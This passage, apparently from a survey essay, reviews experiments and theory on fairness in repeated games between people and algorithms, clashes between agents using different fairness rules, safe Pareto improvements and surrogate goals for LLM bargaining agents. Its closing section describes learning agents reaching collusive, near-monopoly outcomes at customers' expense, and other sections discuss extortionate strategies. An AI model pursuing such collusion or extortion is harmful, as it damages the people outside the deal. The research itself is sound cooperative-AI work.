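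The evidence that people avoided alternation because of its risk is weaker, since the gamble was not large. Suppose a player gives up the squares in the first round of a 15-round match, and returns to the even split if the partner doesn't give them up in the second. If the partner cooperates and they alternate to the end, the player earns $18.00, compared with $13.50 from the even split. If the partner doesn't, the player earns $12.70. The gamble raises the player's expected earnings if the chance of success is more than about 15%.

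This calculation assumes that the partner would accept the even split after a failed attempt. A real player might fear that giving way would look weak and invite more bullying, and Whiting and colleagues suggest that silent players worried about this. But many players may never have weighed this risk. Some didn't see that alternating between squares and triangles was the best plan, and silent pairs who both saw it had no way to agree on who should start. Talking would solve all of these problems, so the large difference between talking and silent pairs doesn't show which problem mattered most.

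Other experiments give some support to the risk explanation. Players in Kuzmics and colleagues' two-player games had no fair alternative within a round, and pairs alternated far more often than in Cason and colleagues' fishing game, where players could share the good spot equally for a lower payoff. A safe alternative may therefore discourage people from taking turns, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

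The finding that silent pairs never alternate is also based on only ten pairs. Even if a quarter of all such pairs would alternate, a sample of ten would have a 6% chance of including none that did. Whiting and colleagues' participants also played only one match. A silent S# might do better with people who have already learned to alternate, as some of Cason and colleagues' students had.

Researchers could test the role of risk by varying how much a player loses from giving way first while keeping the payoff from alternation the same. They could also tell people how the partner will respond, as Duffy and colleagues did with their punishing robots. If people who knew that S# would give way in turn still chose the even split, fear of being exploited could not explain their choice.

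Whiting and colleagues suggest two ways to improve the algorithm. It could predict what people will do and adapt to them, but accurate models of people are hard to build for unfamiliar games, and an agent that always adapted would miss chances to get both players a better deal. Alternatively, it could keep recommending the efficient arrangement while making it easier for people to accept. The third study supports the second approach, since people alternated much more often when the robot explained what it intended to do. The researchers acknowledge that these results come from one game and one algorithm, and that another algorithm might have led people to a different arrangement.

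### A later test with a more cooperative opening

Pedersen and Crandall tested S++ with people again in 2023, alongside three other algorithms. Their algorithm, AlegAATr, has a similar set of strategies but selects them differently. Each strategy depends on assumptions about the partner, such as that punishment will make them cooperate. AlegAATr checks how well these assumptions fit the partner's behaviour and uses the result to predict what each strategy would earn. The version that played with people began with two rounds of cooperation to signal that it was willing to alternate.

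In this experiment, 33 people each played eight 20-round games of the Block Dilemma, two with each algorithm, without knowing which was which. The researchers told ten of them that bullying might benefit them and another ten that cooperating might, and gave the remaining 13 no advice. AlegAATr earned slightly more than S++, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.51). It did significantly better than EEE, an algorithm that mostly repeats whichever strategy has earned it the most so far.

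Opening with cooperation therefore didn't noticeably reduce the algorithm's earnings, but AlegAATr and S++ differ in so many other ways that the experiment can't isolate the effect of the opening. Pedersen and Crandall compared only the algorithms' earnings, so it's unclear whether people got a better deal from AlegAATr than from S++.

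## Experiments on whether people accept a machine's idea of fairness

People who rejected S#'s plans in the Block Dilemma may have disliked the split, the partner or the risk, or may not have understood the plan. Experiments with simpler games come closer to separating these reasons. Some record how people divide money among themselves, some compare human partners with machines, and a few vary how much a program demands.

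### Equality against efficiency

In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (2018), Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen had 112 people bargain in pairs over a short list of ways to share money. Each pair had two minutes to chat and agree, and got nothing if they failed. Everyone played 22 of these games with changing partners. In the games below, one option paid both players the same, and two mirror-image options each favoured one of them. The third column shows how many points the favoured player gains for each point the other loses when they move from the equal option to an unequal one.

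| Equal option | Unequal options | Gain per point lost | Nash rule picks | Chose equal | Chose unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 120 and 40 | 1 | Equal | 95% | 4% |
| 70 each | 120 and 40 | 1.7 | Equal | 83% | 17% |
| 50 each | 70 and 40 | 2 | Unequal | 71% | 27% |
| 60 each | 120 and 40 | 3 | Unequal | 79% | 13% |
| 50 each | 120 and 40 | 7 | Unequal | 46% | 43% |
| 50 each | 240 and 40 | 19 | Unequal | 36% | 51% |

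The egalitarian rule picks the equal option in every row, and the utilitarian rule picks an unequal one in every row but the first, where the totals are the same. Neither rule fits all the choices, and the Nash rule doesn't either. When the equal option fell from 70 each to 60 each, the Nash solution switched to an unequal option, but the share of pairs choosing equality dropped only from 83% to 79%. People seem to want equality until it makes one player lose far more than the other gains.

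In the example game, moving from the egalitarian target to CC has a gain-to-loss ratio of 4. When Galeotti and colleagues offered pairs only two options, one equal and one unequal, 64% chose the equal option when the ratio was 3, and 32% did when it was 7. A pair choosing between the egalitarian and Nash targets might therefore choose either one.

People rarely chose an equal option that was worse for both players. When the alternatives to 50 each were 120 for one player and 60 for the other, only 4% of pairs chose the equal split. When the only alternative was 240 and 60, no pairs did. The egalitarian rule also excludes such options.

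Two other findings matter for an agent that has to present its target. Averaged over all the games, pairs chose equality more often when the list included an unequal option for each player (40%) than when it included only one (35%), as the equal option then looked like a compromise. This violates contraction independence, one of the axioms behind the Nash rule, so the other options an agent mentions can affect whether people accept its target. Many pairs with two mirror-image options also played rock-paper-scissors over chat to decide, and the loser almost always honoured the result. With payoffs of 120 and 40, this gave each player an expected 80, far better than 50 each. Like taking turns, it makes an unequal outcome acceptable by giving both players the same chance of the better role.

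### Equal payoffs or equal gains

Players in those games got nothing if they disagreed, so equal payoffs were also equal gains. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, separated equal payoffs from equal gains by giving players different fallbacks. Their 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. If a pair failed to agree, each player kept a set number of hens and the rest were lost.

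Equal payoffs accounted for 46% of agreements, the Nash solution for 28%, equal gains for 24% and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for 13%. These add up to more than 100% because some agreements fit more than one rule. When one player's hens laid twice as many eggs and both players had the same fallback, each would still get 75 hens under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Most pairs instead gave 50 hens to the player with the better layers and 100 to the other, so that both earned the same. People who can see each other's earnings therefore don't follow scale-invariant rules.

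Participants also paid little attention to fallbacks. If all hens are equally productive, the Nash and egalitarian rules both give a player half a hen more for each extra hen in their fallback. In most of the experiment's situations, the actual effect was less than a tenth of a hen. Some people even accepted less than they would have had without a deal. In games where an equal split gave the stronger player 17% less than their fallback, 32% of agreements were equal. About 19% were equal when the split gave that player 44% less, and none were when it gave 62% less.

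A rule known as deal-me-out came closest to the agreements on average. It equalizes payoffs unless that would leave a player below their fallback. That player then gets exactly the fallback, and the other gets the rest. If Column had the harmful action H from the section on fairness rules, the egalitarian target would move in its favour, but deal-me-out would still pick (2.4, 2.4) because Column's own security value would still be 1. These results therefore support using security values to check what is enforceable, not to decide what is fair. This support is limited because the experimenters assigned the fallbacks at random. People may give more weight to an advantage that a player has earned, and may react differently again to a threat.

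Deal-me-out also has a disadvantage for the agent. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the player with the weaker fallback refused to take less than the other player. An agent with a strong fallback can therefore end up with no deal even when every standard rule entitles it to more.

### Whether people treat machines like people

Equalizing money makes sense between two people who will both spend it, but it's less clear why anyone should care how many points a program earns. The ultimatum game can test whether people do. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In *Money talks*, people rejected 34% of offers from human proposers but only 18% of those from computers. But in *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, which added a third player who received a share but had no say, responders accepted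 52% of human offers and 53% of computer offers.

Being lenient towards a machine is different from giving up money for it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat in Japan of a US experiment that Karpus and others published in 2021. About 600 people in each country took part, and each played one game once, with either a person or an AI agent. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role did.

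In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The table shows how often people cooperated as the second player and in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

| Game and country | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, United States | 75% | 34% |
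| Trust game, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Both differences were statistically significant in the United States, and neither was in Japan. Americans did not expect the AI to be much less cooperative than a person, but many took advantage of it when it did cooperate. Those who did felt little guilt, rating it 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 among people in Japan who exploited an AI. Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so attitudes in either country may have changed since.

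*Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a machine could win people over by cooperating for longer, which one-round games can't show. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++, the algorithm behind S#. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the rest the opposite.

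People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with human partners. Cooperation declined over time between people but stayed steady with S++. However, believing that the partner was a machine lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the algorithm's advantage. Neither 50 rounds of experience nor advice removed this effect. Another 190 people heard that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but they behaved much as if they had not heard it.

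Part of the loss may come from how the algorithm responds to defection. A partner's defections lower the aspiration level of S++, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that the level fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. A small initial reluctance could therefore grow as each side adjusted to the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also cooperated less with human partners they believed to be bots.

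### Changing what the program demands

In all these comparisons of people and machines, the researchers changed the partner or its label. To learn whether the division a partner aims for matters, they have to change that division and keep the partner the same. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski came close to this in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014). They had 60 German students each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a computer.

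The programs used zero-determinant strategies, a family that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered. A program using one cooperates with a probability that depends only on what both players did in the last round. The probabilities are chosen to fix a straight-line relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. On a scale where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, the harshest program ensured that its average payoff exceeded 1 by three times as much as the person's did. A person who always cooperated with it would average about 1.91, while the program would average 3.73. The most generous program instead ensured that any shortfall below 3 was only a third as large for the person as for the program. If the person always cooperated with it, both would average 3.

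A person who cared only about money should always cooperate with either program. The incentive is slightly stronger with the extortionate one, because always defecting against it pays 1 and full cooperation adds 0.91. Always defecting against the generous program pays about 2.23, so full cooperation adds only 0.77. Yet students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the two extortionate programs and 68% with the two generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous one. The extortionate programs outscored each opponent but earned less overall than the generous programs, whose payoffs were more than 18% higher.

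Hilbe and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a concern for fairness, since refusing to cooperate cost the students money but cost the extortioner more. A simpler possibility is that students were responding to the program's previous move. They cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. If they had followed those two averages regardless of how payoffs were divided, they would in the long run have cooperated in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones, which is three quarters of the observed gap. This is only a rough check, because the averages combine students who faced different programs. But the generous programs also opened with cooperation and forgave defections more readily, so the experiment varied more than the division of payoffs each program aimed for.

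### When people know it is a computer

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strongest programs. They told half the students that their opponent was a computer, and had half play 500 rounds instead of 60.

Students who didn't know they were playing a program cooperated more with the generous program than with the extortionate one, even over 500 rounds. So did students who knew but played only 60 rounds. Students who knew and played 500 rounds cooperated about equally with both, in 68% of rounds with the extortionate program and 65% with the generous one. Against these students, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. By the programs' payoff formulas, the students averaged about 1.65 against the extortionate program and 2.75 against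 the generous one.

People can therefore come to accept a very unequal division from a machine. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a computer than from a person. Another reason could be that the students assumed a computer's strategy was fixed. Refusing to cooperate can't make a fixed program offer more, as it might a person, so the best reply is to take what is available. If so, the result won't carry over to an agent such as S++, which lowers its demands when its partner refuses and so gives people who realise this good reason to hold out.

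People may also accept a partner's behavior within a match but not want to play with that partner again. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paid some students a bonus for outscoring their human partner, which led several to play much like the extortionate programs. Students then rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners of extortioners gave an average of 5.1 when only the extortioner could earn the bonus, but a nearly neutral 3.5 when both players could compete for it. Partners of generous players in games without a bonus gave 2.0. Each average comes from only eight to eleven pairs, and both players were human. But if people can leave, as in the games with restarts, a self-serving agent may lose partners who would have tolerated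 it in the laboratory.

### Why people refuse

Dislike of inequality can't explain these results on its own. Unequal payoffs are just as unequal when a computer causes them, but the students in Wang and colleagues' study stopped resisting once they knew about the computer and had time to learn. Inequality seems to matter more when people can do something about it. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, people rejected 33% of unfair offers in a standard ultimatum game, but only 6.5% when a rejection left the proposer's money untouched and so neither punished the proposer nor narrowed the gap.

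The American trust game results best fit the explanation that people doubt a machine can be wronged. The second player has already seen the first cooperate and faces no risk, so neither fear of exploitation nor confusion about the AI's plan can explain why so many people took all the money. The low guilt ratings also fit this explanation. The Japanese results suggest that this attitude isn't universal, although the two groups may have differed in ways other than culture.

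Fear of being exploited is more plausible in the prisoner's dilemma, where players choose at the same time. If people were mainly afraid of bots, they should have been more cautious with them from the first round, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no clear difference there. The difference appeared in the second and third rounds, whether the partner had previously cooperated or defected. People seem to have been less willing to return a bot's cooperation or forgive its defections, which suggests indifference more than fear. A modest amount of fear in the first round could still have gone undetected.

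People probably also fail to cooperate because they don't see the machine's plan. Zero-determinant strategies make random choices, so players need many rounds to learn that cooperating raises their payoff. In Wang and colleagues' 500-round games against an extortioner, cooperation rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred among players who knew it was a computer. Students who didn't know showed no such rise, so time alone wasn't enough. Someone who believes the extortioner is a person may read its random defections as insults, retaliate, and never discover what steady cooperation would earn.

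Much of this evidence fits the idea that people pursue their own earnings more single-mindedly when their partner is a machine. They accept low offers from it, keep the money it entrusts to them, and eventually submit to its extortion. The S++ experiment fits less well, because telling people that their partner was a bot reduced cooperation even though people who cooperated more with S++ also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). Some people may not have noticed that cooperation was worthwhile. An agent could address this by explaining its plan, as the talking robot did.

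### The missing comparison

None of these experiments directly compares the fairness rules in repeated play with a machine. The extortionate and generous programs differ in how much they demand, but they don't represent the egalitarian, Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky targets. The prisoner's dilemma they played is also symmetric, so all three rules would pick mutual cooperation. In the bargaining experiments that distinguish between the rules, people negotiated with other people and changed partners after each game.

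Work with language models has not yet filled this gap. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people each played three 50-round prisoner's dilemmas with language-model agents. The researchers varied how they described the partner, sometimes calling it human, but the agents' goal was always to maximize their own score. Models also cannot easily replace human participants. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models in repeated games, and all five cooperated at different rates from people. Larger models might do better, but a designer would have to check them against human data first.

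The example game would be suitable for testing this. A program playing Row could aim for (2.4, 2.4) with half the participants and (4, 2) with the other half, using the same punishments and announcing its schedule in both cases. Participants would play Column and could refuse either target, with the same loss to the program in each punished round. Swapping the roles would show whether people object to the Nash target itself or only to getting less than the other player. Telling half of each group that their partner is a program would show whether the objection depends on who proposes the target.

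Such a test would need more people than most of these experiments had. If 65% of participants accepted one target and 50% accepted the other, researchers would need about 170 people per target for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hilbe and colleagues had 30 participants for each kind of program, which was enough only because the effect was large.

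## When two agents compute different fair targets

An agent that punishes deviations needs a target to compare play against, and two fair-minded agents can compute different targets. Suppose Row and Column use agents from different designers, and the agents can't communicate. Row's agent follows the Nash rule and expects CC in every round. Column's agent follows the egalitarian rule and expects three rounds of CC and then two of CD. Both agents enforce their targets with Littman and Stone's strategies.

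### Twenty rounds of punishment

One round of punishment is enough to deter Column from abandoning CC, but deterring Row from abandoning the egalitarian schedule takes four. Row's agent therefore punishes for one round and Column's agent for four.

| Rounds | Play | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | CC, CC, CC | Both schedules call for CC. |
| 4 | CD | Column's agent begins its two rounds of D. Row's agent takes this for a deviation. |
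| 5 | DD | Row's agent punishes. Column's agent expected C, so it takes this for a deviation too. |
| 6–9 | CD, DD, CD, DD | Column's agent punishes. Row's agent keeps returning to C, meets D and punishes again. |
| 10 | CD | Column's agent resumes its schedule at the interrupted round. |
| 11 | DC | Row's agent punishes round 10 just as Column's agent returns to C. |
| 12–15 | CD, DD, CD, DD | Column's agent punishes round 11. |
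| 16–18 | CC, CC, CC | The schedules agree again. |
| 19–20 | CD, DD | The conflict starts over. |

After twenty rounds, Row's total is 37 and Column's is 39. Playing CC every round would have given them 80 and 40, and the egalitarian schedule would have given them 48 each. In the long run, Row averages 1.6 per round and Column averages 1.93, so each would do better by accepting the other's target.

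Harsher punishment makes the outcome worse. If Row's agent also punishes for four rounds, the agents never return to CC. They repeat a cycle of one round of CD and four of DD, which averages (0.8, 1.4) and leaves Row below its security value. If both punish forever, they play DD from round 5 on and average (1, 1). Row would then gain 1.4 per round by accepting the egalitarian target, and Column would gain 1 per round by accepting CC.

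Better-designed punishments could help only a little. Column's agent has to prevent Row from averaging more than 2.4 against it, since otherwise Row would have a reason to abandon the egalitarian schedule. For the same reason, Row's agent has to hold Column to an average of at most 2. The best these agents can do together is therefore (2.4, 2). *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar argument to show that an agent can get a better result with partners who follow other rules only by giving some partner a reason to deviate, which makes it exploitable.

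### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues also tested what happens when designers train agents separately. They describe each agent's standard with a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both players together. They call a conflict between these standards normative disagreement.

Their simplest test is an unequal Battle of the Sexes. The players get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. The utilitarian rule selects B, the egalitarian rule selects S, and the Nash rule selects an even mixture of the two, with average payoffs of (3, 1.5). This disagreement doesn't arise in a symmetric version with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), because every impartial rule accepts a fair coin toss between the two outcomes.

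The second test is a grid game in which two coins appear at a time. The players must step on one coin together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the other. Always sharing the first coin gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the player who benefits less therefore takes the second coin occasionally.

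The agents used approximate Markov tit-for-tat, modified to try to maximise any given welfare function and to punish by minimising the partner's payoff. Some maximised the total payoff, and others maximised the total minus a penalty for differences between the players' running totals. The table shows the scores of pairs in the grid game, where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 means the result was the best possible by at least one of the two welfare functions.

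| First player accepts | Second player: total payoff | Second player: inequality penalty | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different standards ruined cooperation in one combination (0.12) but not in the reverse one (0.92), probably because agents clash only when each has the standard that favours its own player. The same is true of the example game. If Row's agent were egalitarian and Column's followed the Nash rule, Column's agent would never claim its two rounds of D. The two agents would play CC forever, as long as Row's agent didn't punish Column for being too generous.

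The agents in the last row and column each have a list of welfare functions and can switch between them. When such an agent sees an unexpected action, it first checks whether the action fits another function on its list. If so, it picks a new function at random from the list. It punishes only if no function fits. Making one agent flexible raised the score of the worst pairing from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. In the unequal Battle of the Sexes, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

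Agents can also disagree without any explicit fairness standard. Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its partner learns. Separately trained agents all cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the unequal Battle of the Sexes, different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

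Later experiments show why a designer might still prefer a stubborn agent. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) includes simulated players that held out for their favourite outcome in the Battle of the Sexes. Two such players got nothing when paired with each other, but each got its favourite outcome against every learning agent, because the learners adapted.

Language models may be less demanding. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, models bargaining with other models typically demanded between 32% and 51% of the total, whether or not they tended to cooperate in other games. Average demands like these would seldom clash when an equal split is the obvious division, but they are weak evidence about games where different fairness rules lead to different divisions.

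### Sharing a rule

The simplest remedy is for all designers to adopt the same rule, but the agents could still disagree about the payoffs. The egalitarian schedule depends on the units, so two egalitarian agents that entered Column's payoffs in different units would punish each other as the agents above do. The Nash rule avoids this particular problem because its schedule does not depend on the units.

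As with taking turns, the agents also have to agree on the order of play. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) uses an external device to coordinate the agents' choices after a bargaining rule has selected the arrangement. A published standard that fixed the rule, the units, the order and the starting point would also coordinate their choices. The main difficulty is political, since Row's designer would lobby for the Nash rule and Column's for the egalitarian one.

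### Accepting any reasonable target

Flexible agents like those of Stastny and colleagues don't need an agreed standard, but their partners can exploit them. If Row's agent accepts both the Nash and the egalitarian targets, Column's designer can build an agent that accepts only the egalitarian one, and Row then gets 2.4 instead of 4.

Whether a designer should build a flexible agent depends on the partners it will meet. Suppose that a flexible agent always ends up with its partner's favourite target, and that two rigid agents end up at (1, 1). A rigid agent then gets Row a payoff of 4 against a flexible partner and 1 against a rigid one, while a flexible agent gets Row 2.4 against either. Row does better with a rigid agent if fewer than 53% of partners are rigid. For Column the threshold is 29%. These thresholds equal the risks of collapse in the bargaining argument for the Nash rule, because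 the designers face the same gamble. If both designers expect mostly flexible partners, both build rigid agents, which end up at (1, 1).

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, describes a version of this problem with binding commitments. Two AIs could each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done.

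The choice of acceptable rules also matters. If the list includes the utilitarian rule, Row can use it to justify asking for (5.5, 1), and Column gains nothing from agreeing. Requiring every target to give both players a substantial gain would exclude that target, but the designers would then have to agree on what counts as substantial.

### Conceding gradually

Agents can also start with high demands and lower them until the demands are compatible. In the example game, Row would begin by asking for 5.5 and Column for 2.75. The result depends on how fast each concedes:

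| How they concede | Result |
|---|---|
| Each gives up the same share of its largest possible gain | (3.74, 2.07) |
| Each gives up the same number of points | (4.45, 1.70) |
| Column gives up its share twice as fast as Row | (4.29, 1.81) |

The first result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky target. Choosing how fast an agent concedes therefore means choosing a fairness rule, and each designer has a reason to make its agent concede more slowly.

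Learning agents could haggle like this without exchanging offers. In a proposal called infra-Bayesian haggling, each agent has a list of hypotheses about how its partner will respond to it, and acts on the most profitable one that its experience hasn't ruled out. Both players might start by playing D, each hypothesizing that the other will tolerate it. When experience rules that out, they move on to less profitable hypotheses.

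Even when their demands are compatible, the agents still have to start the same schedule together. The proposal therefore includes hypotheses in which the partner cooperates only after a certain sequence of moves, which works like a password. The agents settle when they happen to finish their passwords at the same time. This could take a very long time, and the argument that two such agents usually reach an efficient result is still informal.

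With three players, gradual concession can end badly even if everyone concedes at the same pace. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 3, 2 or 1. They get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. Any other requests give everyone nothing. All three start at 3, get nothing, and drop to 2. Alice and Bob then get what they asked for and stop conceding. The result is (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for everyone.

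### Making disagreement less costly

If the agents may fail to agree, their designers can try to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no player worse off than before, however the bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative who can demand the desert or hold back:

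- If both send armies to demand it, they fight a war worth −3 to each.
- If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0.
- If both hold back, each gets 1.

The countries could also leave their armies at home. If both made their demands unarmed, the outcome would be harmless and worth 1 to each country, but neither wants to be unarmed if the other is armed.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution, both countries give their representatives binding instructions to use only the unarmed options and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The representatives face the same choices and incentives as before, so they should make the same decisions. Whenever they would have started a war, each country gets 1 instead of −3. If each representative makes a demand with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they would have started a war in one case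 out of 16, so the instructions gain each country 0.25 on average.

The countries must trust that the representatives will treat the two versions alike, but they don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or predict who would have got it. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other country gives matching ones, because an armed country could exploit an unarmed one. Finding such an improvement is NP-complete in general, but it takes only polynomial time if the designers can create new options and assign any feasible payoffs to them.

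Row and Column's designers could similarly agree that if their agents would otherwise punish each other forever, the agents will instead repeat a schedule of 19 rounds of CC, 8 of CD and 8 of DD. The average payoffs are (2.4, 2), so each player gets what it would have got by accepting the other's target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the scheme in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers the same protection, and each agent prefers to take part under certain assumptions about its partner.

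The safety net can create moral hazard. If neither agent does worse by failing to agree than by giving in, neither has any reason to give in, and both may demand more. If Row's agent responds to the safety net by asking for (5.35, 1.1) instead of CC, Column's protected payoff falls from 2 to 1.1. Column's designer should therefore join only if Row's agent makes the same demands it would have made without the agreement, which may be hard to verify.

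The designers could also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Schedules worth (3, 2.1) and (2.5, 2.3) are both better for both players than one worth (2.4, 2), but each player prefers a different one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) measured this problem on randomly generated games. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements larger and more common, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one.

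They also propose selling the risk of failure to an outsider. In their version of Chicken, the players' total payoff is −18 if both stand firm and 6 otherwise. The players promise to avoid the crash and to pay the outsider 24 whenever both would have stood firm, which leaves them with the same −18. In the equilibrium where each stands firm one time in six, this promise is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. If the outsider pays that much in advance, the players' expected total rises from 5.33 to 6, the highest possible. The players keep their original incentives only if the outsider can't influence the game and the price doesn't affect what they expect of each other.

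Such schemes require agents to respond to a harmless substitute threat exactly as they would to the real one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 101 scenarios. In a typical scenario, someone threatens to burn $100, and the agent should give in as often as it would if they threatened to spend the money on advertisements attacking its client. Simply telling the model to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model detects the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one and responds to that in a fresh context. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

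### Working out the partner's standard

Row's agent could have avoided the conflict by recognising Column's schedule. Suppose it thinks Column is equally likely to be following the egalitarian schedule or defecting at random in 40% of rounds. If Column plays C, C, C, D, D, the probability that it is following the schedule rises to 97%. Row's agent has to keep playing C for those five rounds to find out, which barely lowers its average payoff in a long game.

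Kleiman-Weiner and others built an agent that makes inferences of this kind. In Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator maximises

own payoff + b × partner's payoff,

where b is the probability it assigns to its partner having the same utility function. It starts at 0.5 and updates b after each action. The agent can tell justified retaliation from selfishness, because it considers what its partner believed at the time. If Alice refuses to help Bob just after he refused to help her, Bob doesn't conclude that she is selfish.

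In simulated populations, this agent became the most common type once pairs interacted at least three times, and it coped with frequent accidental actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator" because it values only partners that it believes share its own standard. It might correctly identify an egalitarian partner and then stop valuing that partner's payoff, so recognising a different standard helps only if the agent will also cooperate with those who hold it.

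Sharing a standard isn't always enough either. In the example game, if Row fully trusts its partner, it values CC at 4 + 2 = 6 and DC at 7 + 0 = 7, so it plays D. If Column also trusts its partner, it values DC at 7 and DD at 2, so it plays C. They would repeat DC, leaving Column with nothing. Row's D wouldn't make Column suspicious, because a selfish player, an altruist and a reciprocator would all choose it.

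Inference also can't show whether an agent sincerely holds a standard. Column does better under the egalitarian rule than under the Nash rule, so a purely self-interested Column has an incentive to act like an egalitarian.

### Leaving the choice to learning

Designers could instead let the agents learn together and accept whatever equilibrium they reach, which will depend on how they learn. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to take a rule that selects equilibria in one-round games and build it into agents that learn in games with several states, so that they reach the same kind of equilibrium.

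Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse a procedure that favours the worse-off player. Each player has a belief about how the others act and plays close to its best reply:

1. After a long stretch of play, a player may test its belief against what it has observed.
2. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random.
3. If the belief passes, the player usually keeps it, but explores by drawing a new one with probability ξ^f(V). Here ξ is a small number, V is the player's payoff, and f is an increasing function chosen by the designer.

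Players who are doing well therefore explore less. Wang and Wu prove that as ξ shrinks towards zero, the players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximize the smallest f(V).

To see why, let f(V) be a player's average payoff in the example game and let ξ be 0.01. At CC, Column gets 2, so it explores after one passed test in 10,000. At (2.4, 2.4), each player explores after about one in 63,000. CC breaks down more often, so players with enough memory and patience to sustain either arrangement end up close to the egalitarian target. Wang and Wu also prove that remembering more past rounds never lowers the smallest f(V) that learning selects.

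The designers can still bias the result, so their disagreement about fairness becomes a disagreement about how often each agent should explore. If Row's designer sets f(V) to half of Row's payoff, Row explores more often at any given payoff, and learning selects CC. Column's designer can respond by doing the same, which moves the result back to (2.4, 2.4).

An arrangement that is fair to the players may be bad for everyone else. Wang and Wu apply their result to competing firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe one another accurately, suitable settings lead them to outcomes where the lowest profit among the firms is higher than it would be under ordinary competition. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly, at their customers' expense.
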